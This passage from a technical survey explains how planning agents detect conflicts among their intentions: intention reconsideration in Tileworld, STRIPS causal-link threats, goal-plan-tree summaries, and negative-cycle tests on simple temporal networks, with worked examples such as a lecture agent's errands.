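The logic is still a useful standard for judging a checker, because it defines the right answer even when that answer is slow to compute. Van Zee and colleagues show that a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula of their logic is satisfiable. They don't establish how long this takes in general, but note that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a closely related logic.

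Requiring an exact time for every action can also cause false alarms. Suppose the lecture agent skips the lecture and enters the visitor's pickup for 12:25 and the car's return for 13:00. The drive takes 40 minutes, so the database would report a conflict, even though the agent could do both by moving the pickup to 12:00.

### When to reconsider an earlier intention

The compatibility filter saves an agent time by ruling out options that clash with its plans, but an agent that never reconsidered those plans would miss every opportunity the filter ruled out. Reconsidering them whenever anything changed would use up the time saved. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option leads it to reconsider its plans, and bold when it keeps its plans without reconsidering them.

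Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, illustrates the choice. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display, intending to replace the picture tube, and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Was that the better policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes, and turns it up | Yes, because this saves an expensive tube |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Yes, and repairs it | No, because deliberating cost more than it gained |
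| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Yes, and replaces it as planned | No, because deliberating changed nothing |
| A spare tube that is worse than its own | No | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to assess | No | No, because it missed a worthwhile improvement |
| A spare tube that is slightly better but slow to assess | No | Yes, because assessing it would have delayed important work |

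No design can get all of these cases right. To reconsider only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would have to know the result of deliberating in advance, and then it could adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can make the override trigger more easily, which tends to reduce missed opportunities but increase needless deliberation, or less easily, which tends to do the reverse. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the threshold itself, raising it when it wastes time deliberating and lowering it when it misses opportunities.

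### Experiments in Tileworld

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot and world for comparing such policies. The world changes unpredictably, and an experimenter can adjust both it and the robot. The robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, and scores points for each hole it fills. New holes appear as it works, so it has to decide whether to keep heading for the hole it has chosen.

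Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, sets out how their robot makes this decision. The override triggers when the new hole is worth more than the current one by more than some margin v:

(points for the new hole) − (points for the current hole) > v.

The robot then deliberates. In the more sophisticated version, it divides each hole's score by the work involved, measured as the robot's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed.

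Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot is heading for a 6-point hole four steps away. The hole needs two tiles, which lie one and two steps from it, so its value is 6/(4 + 2 + 4) = 0.6. A 9-point hole then appears twelve steps away, with tiles four and five steps from it, so its value is 9/(12 + 8 + 10) = 0.3. If v is 2, the difference of 3 points triggers the override, and the robot deliberates and finds that its original choice was better. If v is 4, the robot carries on without deliberating, but it would also ignore a 9-point hole right beside it.

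In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared simpler policies in a variant of Tileworld. As Cariani reports, one agent reconsidered at every clock tick, another after a fixed number of ticks, and a third only after finishing what it was doing. The third did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time deliberating midway, while the first did best when the world changed very fast.

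These results support the idea that the right amount of reconsideration depends on the environment. They are less useful for deciding when to reconsider a particular plan, because the policies depend only on elapsed time. Cariani argues that an agent should respond to what has changed, not to how much time has passed. The experiments also measured points scored, not conflicts found, so they don't show how often an agent should check its plans for consistency.

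### Signals that are cheap to read

In a more general approach, the agent reasons about whether further reasoning is worthwhile. Schut and Wooldridge describe one such method, in which the agent compares, at each moment, the expected value of deliberating with that of acting. The comparison takes time, so in practice the agent has to rely on rough estimates.

Cariani discusses a Tileworld rule of this kind from Martijn Schut and colleagues. The agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than its distance from its current target, it carries on. For example, an agent six steps from its target, with an average distance of eight, would carry on after one new hole (8/1 is more than 6) but reconsider after two (8/2 is less than 6). Cariani doubts that these numbers are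 good estimates of the value of deliberating, because they don't reflect how many points the holes are worth or how close the new ones are.

Pollack and Ringuette's rule is based on points, so it would be a poor guide for an agent with a different aim. Suppose an agent wants to reach a target score as soon as possible and needs three more points. As it walks towards a distant 10-point hole, a 3-point hole opens beside it. The new hole is clearly better for the agent's purpose, but under the rule the agent ignores it because it is worth fewer points. The agent could instead compare the overall desirability of the two options, but working that out is what deliberation is for, so the override would no longer be quick to compute.

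Cariani proposes that the agent look at the separate factors that make an option desirable, such as points and distance, and use only those it can read at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders when a new option is much better than its current one on at least one of these factors:

dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ.

Here dᵢ measures how good an option is with respect to factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only factor. With distance as a second factor, the agent would notice a hole right beside it even if the hole were worth little. The agent ignores factors that take a lot of computation when deciding whether to reconsider, but it can take them into account once it deliberates.

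The proposal will sometimes lead the agent to deliberate needlessly, since an option that is much better in one respect may be much worse in others. Cariani accepts that an override that takes little computation has to be an imperfect predictor of deliberation. He doesn't say how to set the thresholds, and he calls for simulations to compare his account with the alternatives.

His rule also doesn't detect conflicts. It compares a new option with the one the agent has already chosen in answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill next. Cariani's consistency requirement is that the agent's plans contain at most one answer to each question. The lecture agent meets this requirement, because when to leave the lecture, who will collect the visitor and when to return the car are different questions. Its plans still conflict, but the conflict doesn't present it with an attractive new option,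 so the rule doesn't make it reconsider.

Signals that take little computation could still help if the agent also monitored signs of trouble, such as how little time it has to spare. With only the lecture and the car to plan for, the lecture agent would reach the depot at 12:30, half an hour early. Going through the station would take 25 + 40 = 65 minutes instead of 30, which adds 35 minutes. If the agent had kept a note of its spare half hour, one subtraction would have shown that the detour was too long, and the agent could have looked more closely before it agreed to meet the visitor.

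## Finding steps and goals that interfere with one another

Most planning programs look for conflicts between individual steps rather than whole errands. They record what each step needs and what it changes, then search for a step that would destroy something another step still needs. Researchers first developed this method for robots stacking toy blocks, and later extended it to agents that pursue several goals before deciding how to achieve them.

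### What a step needs and what it changes

The usual way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A state is a list of the facts that are true, and anything missing from the list counts as false. To apply an action, the program checks the action's preconditions against the list, then deletes the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true.

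Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, give the example of an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Before anyone can build a shelter, the area must be secured and evacuated, and there must be no detected shocks. Once the shelter is built, the area no longer counts as evacuated.

Suppose the agent wants two shelters in the same area. Each building job needs the area to be evacuated and deletes that fact when it finishes, so whichever job comes first blocks the other. A program can detect this by comparing what each job needs with what the other deletes, without knowing anything else about shelters.

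Making a fact false does no harm if no later step needs it. In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, Pollock (1998) therefore defines two plans as interfering destructively when a step of the combined plan makes a subgoal false before that subgoal has served its purpose.

### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of interference involves three blocks. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

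If the robot tries to get A onto B first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up at the bottom of a stack of three, and the robot has to take the stack apart to reach it. The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER could not find the shortest solution.

Tate (1974) reports in *Interacting Goals* how two programs of the time handled the problem of putting block A on B and B on C. STRIPS produced a plan with five steps: clear A, put A on B, clear B, put B on C, and put A on B again. Its plan was even longer when the goals were given in the other order. HACKER recorded the goals it had achieved and checked for actions that would undo them. When it detected that A was no longer on B, it would try the goals in reverse order, which also fails.

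In the shortest plan, the robot moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. The first and last steps serve the goal of having A on B, and the middle step serves the goal of having B on C, so a program that finishes one goal before starting the other can't find this plan. Tate argued in *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (1975) that the problem solvers of the day could not handle some interactions of this kind because they could reorder goals only within a single level of the hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

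The two goals are compatible, and only the plans for achieving them separately interfere with each other. A checker that tried one whole plan after the other, in both orders, and reported a conflict would raise a false alarm.

### Causal links and threats

A planner can avoid this mistake by leaving steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH, from the mid-1970s, did this. It used procedures called critics to inspect the unfinished plan. When one of these critics found a step that would delete another step's precondition, it put the step that needed the precondition first. Bratman and colleagues compare their partial plans to NOAH's, but they want agents to act on partial plans, while NOAH used them only to build complete ones.

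Later planners, including SNLP and UCPOP, also record why each step is in the plan. They do this with causal links. The link

i —p→ j

records that step i supplies condition p to step j. A step k threatens the link if it deletes p and the ordering so far allows i < k < j. The method goes as follows:

1. Begin with two dummy steps. The effects of Start are the facts that are true at the outset, and the preconditions of Finish are the goals.
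2. Pick a precondition p of some step j that has no link yet. Choose a step i that makes p true, either from the plan or by adding a new one. Put i before j and record the link.
3. Look for steps that threaten any of the links.
4. Remove each threat by moving k before i or after j. If the description of k leaves an object open, the planner can instead require that object to be different from the one in p.
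5. If none of these repairs works, go back and make a different choice. Stop when every precondition has a link and no threats remain.

For the three blocks, the planner needs the following steps, where "clear" means that nothing is on top of a block.

| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C on A, C clear | C on table, A clear | C on A |
| Move B from the table onto C | B on table, B clear, C clear | B on C | B on table, C clear |
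| Move A from the table onto B | A on table, A clear, B clear | A on B | A on table, B clear |

Start supplies "B clear" to the step that moves B. Moving A onto B would delete that fact, and since nothing can come before Start, the planner puts the move of A after the move of B. Start also supplies "C clear" to the step that moves C. Moving B onto C would delete it, so the planner puts the move of B after the move of C. These two repairs produce the three-step plan without the planner having to choose which goal to achieve first.

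The last kind of repair would be useful if the first step didn't specify where to move C. Moving it onto B would delete "B clear", so the planner would rule out B and choose the destination later.

Sometimes no repair exists, because step k has to fall between i and j for some other reason or because two repairs require opposite orders. In the shelter example, Start supplies "evacuated" to both building jobs. Each job threatens the other's link, so each would have to come after the other. The planner can resolve this only by finding another source for "evacuated", such as a second evacuation between the two jobs. If no available action can evacuate the area again, the agent can't have both shelters.

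A threat that the planner can't repair shows only that one set of steps and links fails. The goals conflict only if every alternative also fails. A planner that can always add another step may never finish checking the alternatives, so designers often limit the length of plans.

A finished plan is easier to check, because a program can replay it. Validators such as VAL, which organisers of planning competitions have used to check entries, do this and report any precondition that fails. With the plan "clear A, put A on B, put B on C", a validator would stop at the third step because A is on top of B. Researchers also translate plans written by language models into a validator's format and check them this way.

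### Goals with several possible plans

Many agent programs do little planning of their own. Belief-desire-intention agents, which build on Bratman's ideas, choose as they run from a library of plans that programmers supply. They often pursue several goals in parallel, and Yao (2017) points out in *Robust execution of belief-desire-intention-based agent programs* that interleaving the steps of different plans can cause the plans to conflict. Winikoff, in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, found that most agent platforms gave no help in detecting interactions between goals, so an agent could interfere with itself.

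To detect interference, an agent needs a record of what its goals are for. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish between a goal's description of the state the agent is trying to bring about and its set of plans for achieving that state. An agent that stores only the procedure "drive to site A" can drive there, but it can't tell that driving on to site B would defeat the purpose of the trip.

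Researchers represent such an agent's options as a goal-plan tree, in which the agent achieves a goal by completing any one of the plans under it, and completes a plan by completing all of its actions and subgoals. In an example from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen plan includes the subgoal of getting a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.

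The number of ways to complete a tree grows quickly with the number of choices. A goal with ten independent choices among three plans has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 completions, and two such goals have about 3.5 billion combinations. An agent can't compare them all each time someone asks it to do something.

### Summary information

To coordinate several agents, Bradley Clement and Edmund Durfee proposed labelling each goal and plan with a summary of the conditions and effects below it in the tree. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) adapted the idea to the goals of a single agent.

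The summaries mark each condition and effect as certain or merely possible. In simplified form, the rules for passing effects up the tree are:

- An effect is certain for a plan if it is certain for at least one of the plan's parts, because the agent has to complete them all. If it is only possible for some parts and certain for none, it is possible for the plan.
- An effect is certain for a goal if it is certain for every plan that could achieve the goal. If it is certain or possible for only some of the plans, or only possible for all of them, it is possible for the goal.

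Spending money is a possible effect of getting coffee, since only the shop plan costs money. Preconditions follow similar rules, but a plan's summary leaves out those that its own earlier steps satisfy. For example, buying coffee at the shop requires being there, but the shop plan's summary omits this precondition because the plan begins with going to the shop.

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, warn that ignoring the wrong details can produce plans that don't work, or force a planner to backtrack when it discovers an overlooked interaction. Summaries are meant to prevent this by including every condition and effect that could matter, while leaving out some details of timing and which choices would bring about each effect. Clement and his co-authors say a summary often contains exponentially less information than a full list of the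 options.

The search for conflicts starts at the top of the tree. If the summaries of two goals show no possible clash, the program needn't check the plans below them. If they show one, it checks one level down and tries to resolve the problem by restricting the agent's choice of plans or the order in which the agent carries them out. Clement explains that the aim is to bring in only the details needed.

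Programmers don't usually write these summaries themselves. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) describes techniques for extracting them automatically from a library of plans and cites evidence that even weak summaries can considerably reduce backtracking.

### The cash and the book

Bratman, Israel and Pollack's example of an agent who intends to buy a book and to spend all her cash at lunch shows how the labels work. If "all her cash" means the cash she has this morning, lunch requires all of it to be unspent beforehand and leaves it spent. Buying the book in cash also requires unspent cash and uses some of it, so she can't do both, whichever she does first.

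| State of the book plan | Does it need the unspent cash? | Conflict with lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Payment undecided | Possibly | Possible |
| Pay in cash | Certainly | Certain |
| Pay by card | No | None |

While payment is undecided, the conflict is only possible, and her intentions are still strongly consistent. A filter that rejected every plan with a possible conflict would raise a false alarm here and stop her from planning to buy the book.

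But the agent shouldn't ignore a possible conflict either. If she decides how to pay without checking her lunch plan, she may choose cash and create a real conflict. She can prevent this by ruling out cash as soon as she adopts both intentions, or by checking again when she chooses how to pay. The first method limits her options, perhaps unnecessarily, since she might later cancel lunch. The second works only if something reminds her to check.

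### Protecting a condition until it is no longer needed

Thangarajah and colleagues' agent uses summaries to check a new goal before adopting it, then protects its causal links while it acts. Shaw and Bordini describe this in *Towards Alternative Approaches to Reasoning About Goals* with a Mars rover that has soil to test at several sites. The rover drives to site A, but before it has taken a sample there, a second goal requires it to drive to site B. The sampling step still needs the rover to be at site A, so the rover protects that condition and delays the drive to B.

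Making a goal wait is the same repair as a planner moving a threatening step later, but it happens while the agent is acting. Waiting isn't always enough, because two goals could wait forever if each protects a condition that the other has to change. The agent therefore needs to check for such cases before it starts.

According to Shaw and Bordini, Thangarajah's experiments varied how much the goals interacted and how many the agent pursued at once. The agent that checked for interference achieved more goals and took only slightly longer. In related tests of reasoning about limited resources, which used goal-plan trees of two and five levels, the checks typically added about half a second.

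Shaw and Bordini then tested a method that detects interference without summaries. They represented goals and plans as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can occur only when the places leading to it hold tokens. In their abstract test, 20 goals started at random intervals. Each goal set one or three shared variables and later used them, and it failed if another goal had changed a value in the meantime. They ran each version 50 times and also tested a simulated rover with 10, 20 or 30 goals.

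| Test | Goals achieved without checks | Goals achieved with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, heavy interference for long periods | About 21% | All |
| Abstract, normal interference for random periods | 46% | All |
| Rover, interference only | About 75% | All |
| Rover, interference and shared work, fewest goals | 67% | All |
| Rover, interference and shared work, most goals | 54% | All |

"Shared work" means that one plan could serve several goals, as when the rover sends all its results to Earth in a single transmission. In the abstract test, looking for shared work reduced the number of plans the agent carried out by 30% to 47%.

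These gains partly reflect how the researchers designed the tests. They gave the goals plenty of ways to interfere and compared their method with an agent that took no precautions. They didn't test an agent that finished each goal before starting the next, which would also have avoided this kind of interference, though more slowly. They describe the overhead of checking as negligible but left a detailed analysis for later. They also built the Petri nets by hand.

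In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) measured time as well as success, and added resources that run out. When supplies were low or moderate, the agent with checks achieved 36–96% more goals in about the same time, because it started only goals it had the resources to finish. When the goals could also interfere or share work, it achieved more goals in less time, because it carried out fewer plans.

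The same paper shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether some schedule achieves all the goals in a set of goal-plan trees without running out of resources. The proof translates logical formulas into trees. In the formula "(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)", each bracket becomes a subgoal and each item in it becomes a plan. The plans for a and not-a need the same single unit of a resource, so the agent can't carry out both, and it can achieve all its subgoals only if the formula can be true. The quick results in the experiments are consistent with this proof, and Shaw and colleagues suggest that the cases tested may belong to an easier class.

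Shaw and Bordini warn that the amount of summary information may itself grow exponentially with the size of the tree. This is compatible with Clement's claim that summaries are often exponentially smaller than a full list of options, because a summary can be far smaller than the full list and still be too large to use.

### Effects missing from the descriptions

All these methods depend on what the programmer has written about each action. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) likewise notes that planners which break tasks into subtasks rely on the people describing the domain to guide the search.

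The person in the earlier example intends to keep the electricity off while repairing a light fitting and to send a report from a desktop computer. A programmer might describe switching off the mains as making "power on" false, and give sending the report the precondition "computer working". The program won't find a threat unless something in it connects these two facts. If the agent's other beliefs include that the computer needs mains power, the program has missed a latent conflict. If nobody has told the agent this, the conflict is factual.

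Standard planners assume that a table already lists every relevant effect of an agent's actions. Without such a table, the agent has to work out the effects itself. Pollock argues that if it does so using ordinary first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find any interference between two plans, but no method can always establish that there is none. An agent that finds nothing may therefore not know whether to stop looking. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes a reasoning program of the kind Pollock favours, concludes that a planner that has to rule out every threat before combining its plans may never finish.

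In Pollock's solution, the agent assumes that its plans don't interfere, keeps looking for evidence that they do, and revises them if it finds any. If it has found none by the time it needs to act, it goes ahead. He thinks people plan this way and that it isn't a leap of faith, since an agent that demanded certainty could never act. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes carry out plans with conflicts it hasn't found.

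Descriptions that list only which facts are true or false also cannot express deadlines, so they would not show that the lecture agent returns its car five minutes late.

### Conflicts among more goals than the test compares

Comparing goals two at a time can miss a conflict even when the descriptions list every effect, as it did with the lecture agent's errands. Suppose the agent who plans to have lunch and buy a book also intends to put nothing on her card this month. Buying the book might use the cash she needs for lunch, so those two plans have a possible conflict. She might instead buy the book with her card, so that plan also has a possible conflict with the new intention. Neither conflict is certain, but she can't carry out all three intentions.

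She would catch this conflict if she updated the summaries as she went. Once lunch has ruled out paying cash for the book, she has to use the card, so buying the book is certain to conflict with the new intention.

Updating in this way doesn't always work. Suppose she wants to buy three books from three different shops, each of which accepts cash or card. She has enough cash for one book and enough credit for one more. She can buy any two of the books by paying for one in cash and the other by card, so comparing the purchases in pairs reveals no certain conflict and gives her no reason to rule out either way of paying for any book. She has to consider all three purchases together to discover that she can't make them all.

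## Finding conflicts over time and shared resources

The lecture agent's conflict involves deadlines and travel times, so finding it takes arithmetic. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl set out the standard method in *Temporal constraint networks* (1991). In *Maximum Satisfiability of Simple Temporal Problems* (2026), Fichte, Groven and colleagues count thousands of reported applications of the method, from spacecraft to robot scheduling.

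### Simple temporal networks

A simple temporal network consists of time points and constraints. A time point is the moment at which something happens, such as the agent's arrival at the station. Each constraint limits how much later one time point can be than another:

y − x ≤ c.

The same form can express minimum gaps. If y must come at least 40 minutes after x, then x − y ≤ −40. The form can also express clock times if the network includes a reference point such as noon.

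To draw the network, we put an arrow from x to y for each constraint and label it c. A 13:00 deadline for returning the car is an arrow from noon to the car's return, labelled 60. A minimum gap is an arrow from the later event to the earlier one, with a negative label.

In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20 and reaches work 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. Fred spends 40 to 50 minutes in a carpool and reaches work between 8:00 and 8:10. These times are consistent if John drives, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. He could leave at 7:20 and arrive at 7:50, while Fred leaves at 7:30 and arrives at 8:10. But if John takes the bus, which takes at least an hour, the times conflict.

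### The negative-cycle test

The sum of the labels along a path of arrows limits how much later the last point can be than the first. If b is at most 10 minutes after a, and c is at most 5 minutes after b, then c is at most 15 minutes after a. A cycle returns to its starting point, so its sum limits how much later that point can be than itself. If the sum is negative, the point would have to come before itself, which is impossible.

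When John takes the bus, one cycle runs from the reference point to Fred's arrival, then back through Fred's departure, John's arrival and John's departure:

70 − 40 + 20 − 60 − 10 = −20.

John would have to arrive at least 20 minutes earlier than the bus can get him there.

The theorem behind the test, which Dechter and colleagues credit to earlier work, is that some schedule meets all the constraints if and only if no cycle has a negative total. The commuters illustrate why a negative cycle rules out any schedule. For the converse, suppose there are no negative cycles, and let d(x) be the length of the shortest path from the reference point to x, measured by adding up the labels. If an arrow labelled c runs from x to y, then one path to y goes through x and along that arrow, so d(y) ≤ d(x) + c. Rearranging gives the constraint, d(y) − d(x) ≤ c. Scheduling each event x at time d(x) therefore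 satisfies every constraint, and it also gives each event its latest possible time.

A program can run the test with a standard shortest-path algorithm. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm starts with the direct arrows and repeatedly checks whether a detour through another point is shorter. If the distance from any point to itself becomes negative, the constraints conflict. With n time points, this takes about n³ steps, or a million for 100 points. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes distances from a single point, and its running time grows with the number of time points multiplied by the number of constraints. *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018) describes a check with that running time that returns either the earliest workable schedule or a negative cycle, and anyone can then verify the answer by addition.

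These methods work on large networks. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (2023) reports tests on networks of up to 25,600 time points in which the researchers had planted negative cycles. The method that was consistently fastest used Bellman–Ford to find these cycles.

### The lecture agent's two cycles

For the lecture agent, let z be noon, s the time it collects the visitor and d the time it returns the car. Its intentions and travel times give these arrows:

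| Constraint | Arrow | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the visitor by 12:30 | z → s | 30 |
| Return the car by 13:00 | z → d | 60 |
| Reach the station no earlier than 12:25 | s → z | −25 |
| Reach the depot no earlier than 12:30 | d → z | −30 |
| If the visitor comes first, reach the depot at least 40 minutes later | d → s | −40 |
| If the car comes first, reach the station at least 40 minutes later | s → d | −40 |

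If the agent collects the visitor first, the path z → d → s → z is a negative cycle:

60 − 40 − 25 = −5.

This is the five minutes by which the car will be late. If the agent returns the car first, the path z → s → d → z is a negative cycle:

30 − 40 − 30 = −40.

Both orders fail, so the intentions conflict. The test detects the conflict even though any two of the errands are compatible, because a cycle can pass through any number of time points.

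The total also shows how much the agent has to change. Going to the station first would work if the agent left the lecture at 11:55, or if the depot extended its deadline to 13:05. Asking the visitor to wait until 12:40 wouldn't help, because the visitor's deadline isn't part of that cycle, and the visitor would have to wait until 13:10 if the agent went to the depot first. In larger networks it can be much harder to decide what to give up. Fichte and colleagues point out that finding the largest set of constraints that can all be satisfied together is NP-hard.

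### When the order is still open

The lecture agent needed two tests because it could go to the station or the depot first, and a simple temporal network can't represent such alternatives. Dechter and colleagues describe a more general network, in which the gap between two time points may fall in any of several intervals. John's journey, for instance, takes either 30 to 40 minutes or at least 60. Koubarakis and Stergiou, in *Backtracking algorithms for disjunctions of temporal constraints*, also allow alternatives that concern different pairs of time points. A scheduler needs these when two jobs of variable length share a machine. Either job A must end before job B starts, or job B must end before job A starts, and the two alternatives have no time point in common.

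Checking either kind of network is NP-complete. Dechter and colleagues show why it is hard by translating a colouring puzzle, which is also NP-complete, into a schedule. The puzzle is to colour the points of a diagram with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each point becomes an event that must happen at time 1, 2 or 3. Each line becomes a constraint that the gap between its two events is −2, −1, 1 or 2, so they cannot happen at the same time. A workable schedule exists exactly when a valid colouring does, so a fast method for determining whether any such schedule exists would also solve the puzzle quickly.

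The obvious method is to try every combination of choices and run the negative-cycle test on each. Ten errands form 45 pairs, and choosing an order for every pair gives about 35 trillion combinations. Most of these are not possible orders because they contain loops, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. A backtracking program avoids much of this work by making one choice at a time and testing after each one. If "station before depot" alone produces a negative cycle, the program can discard every combination that includes it.

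A proof that errands conflict has to rule out every order, so it can be long, and a user may have no easy way to check that the program searched correctly. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses this problem for planners that choose actions as well as times.

### Journeys of uncertain length

The lecture agent believes that each drive takes a fixed time, but drivers can't control how long they spend in traffic. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (Bhargava and Williams, 2019) describes networks that separate the times a scheduler controls from those it can only observe. The network includes the shortest and longest durations of an uncertain journey.

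The ordinary test is too lenient here because it passes a plan if any combination of times works, as though the agent could choose how long the drive takes. Suppose the drive to the depot takes 35 to 50 minutes, and a clerk has to meet the agent there to inspect the car. Neither can wait more than five minutes for the other, and the clerk's journey takes exactly 20 minutes. The plan passes the test because, if the drive takes 40 minutes, the clerk can set off 20 minutes after the agent and they will arrive together.

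But if the drive takes 35 minutes, the clerk has to set off no more than 20 minutes after the agent. If it takes 50, the clerk has to set off at least 25 minutes after the agent. Twenty minutes into the drive, the agent is still on the road in both cases, so the clerk can't tell which applies. No single strategy therefore works for both drive times.

If the clerk were only three minutes away, the two could solve the problem with a phone call when the agent arrived, and the clerk would set off then. No departure time fixed in advance would work.

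Bhargava and Williams define three properties that separate these cases. In the table, n is the number of time points and m the number of constraints.

| Property | What has to exist | Clerk 20 minutes away | Clerk 3 minutes away | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong controllability | One fixed schedule that works for all durations | No | No | At most about m × n steps |
| Dynamic controllability | A strategy that relies only on durations already observed | No | Yes | At most about n³ steps |
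| Weak controllability | A workable schedule for each set of durations, if the agent knew them in advance | Yes | Yes | coNP-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is one of the hardest for which a program can quickly verify a "no" answer when given evidence for it. Here, the evidence is a set of durations for which every schedule fails. Dynamic controllability is the most useful of the three properties for an agent that can adjust as it goes, and it is fairly quick to check.

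Strong controllability is unrelated to Bratman's strong consistency, despite the similar names. The plan with the distant clerk is strongly consistent because the agent's beliefs allow for a 40-minute drive, in which case the plan would succeed. A checker that reported a latent conflict here would therefore raise a false alarm. However, the agent cannot guarantee success, and whether it should change its plans depends on how bad it would be to miss the clerk.

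In the bachelor's thesis *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories*, Hedea (2025) applied the dynamic test to factory schedules. One program assigned tasks to machines, assuming that every task would take a fixed time. Another turned the resulting schedule into a network with uncertain durations and tested whether it was dynamically controllable. Hedea used standard problems with up to 55 tasks and ten machines, and relaxed the deadlines in steps of ten time units. In most cases, a schedule that worked with fixed task times appeared one step before one that was dynamically controllable. The controllability test took about two seconds.

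Hedea also gives a formula for the slack that deadlines need. Suppose a job has three tasks that take 8 to 12, 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 minutes. The job takes between 23 and 35 minutes, so its deadline has to allow at least 12 minutes more than the shortest time. Hedea calculates this figure for the job that needs the most slack and claims that giving every job that much is enough to make the whole schedule controllable. That can't be right in general, because jobs may have to wait for the same machine. If two jobs each take 8 to 10 minutes on the only machine, the formula sets both deadlines at 10 minutes, but the second job can't finish before minute 16.

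### Money, fuel and machines

Plans can also conflict because they draw on the same limited supply. If plan i uses an amount rᵢ of a supply R that the agent can't top up, the plans fit together only if

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R.

Suppose an electric car has enough charge for 60 kilometres, and its driver plans three trips of 25 kilometres each. The car can complete any two of them, which total 50 kilometres, but not all three, which total 75.

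If the agent can top up the supply, the order of events matters as well as the total. Someone with 50 euros in the bank might owe 40 euros on Monday and 30 on Friday, and expect to receive 25 on Thursday. Her balance goes from 50 to 10, then to 35, then to 5. If the second bill is due on Wednesday instead, the balance drops to −20, although total income and spending are the same. A program therefore has to check the balance after every event.

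A machine can be reused, but it may be able to do only one job at a time. Two jobs for the same machine must then not overlap, but either can go first, so each such machine adds choices of order to the network. Recent planners for teams of robots include such constraints. *CoCoPlan* (2026) defines two tasks as mutually exclusive if they must not overlap in time but can happen in either order. *Learning and Optimizing the Efficacy of Spatio-Temporal Task Allocation* (2026) distinguishes this from a fixed order, such as having to put out a fire before starting repairs.

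Searching through possible orders is slow, so some programs first run a faster check that looks at three time points at a time and rules out gaps between them that can't occur. Dechter and colleagues found that this worked well on small random problems, but they also give a case where it fails. In terms of jobs, suppose four one-hour jobs need the same machine, and each has to start at one, two or three o'clock. Any three of the jobs fit, so the check detects no conflict, but all four together do not. Adding up the hours reveals the conflict, since the jobs need four hours and the machine is available for only three.

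### Checks in recent planning systems

In *HMR-ODTA* (2025), a system for assigning deliveries to mobile robots, each robot keeps a simple temporal network of the requests it has accepted. The system uses the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to test whether a request fits the robot's deadlines, and also accounts for the robot's remaining energy. *HMR-ODTA* incorrectly states that any cycle in the network would indicate a conflict, when only a cycle with a negative total does. For example, if a parcel has to arrive between 10 and 20 minutes after its collection, those two limits form a cycle with a harmless total of 20 − 10 = 10.

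Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, check plans that language models write for machines such as trucks, robotic arms and drones. In their main example, two trucks must reach their destinations within 20 seconds while staying at least a metre apart, and an arm then unloads them. The model's first plan started unloading while the trucks were still moving. A program that examines only the order of events caught the mistake.

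That program returns "unknown" for nearly every constraint with a time limit, because it ignores how long tasks take. It would miss the lecture agent's five-minute shortfall. Dai and colleagues leave such problems to a later stage, where another program tries to work out the machines' movements. At that stage, the trucks' direct routes turned out to put them in the same place at the same time. The model's next plan sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which is too far to travel at one metre per second within the 20-second deadline. Its final plan gave each truck a 20-metre route, which takes exactly 20 seconds.

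The later stage also reports resource conflicts, such as two parallel tasks that need the same arm. The language model uses these reports to revise its plan.

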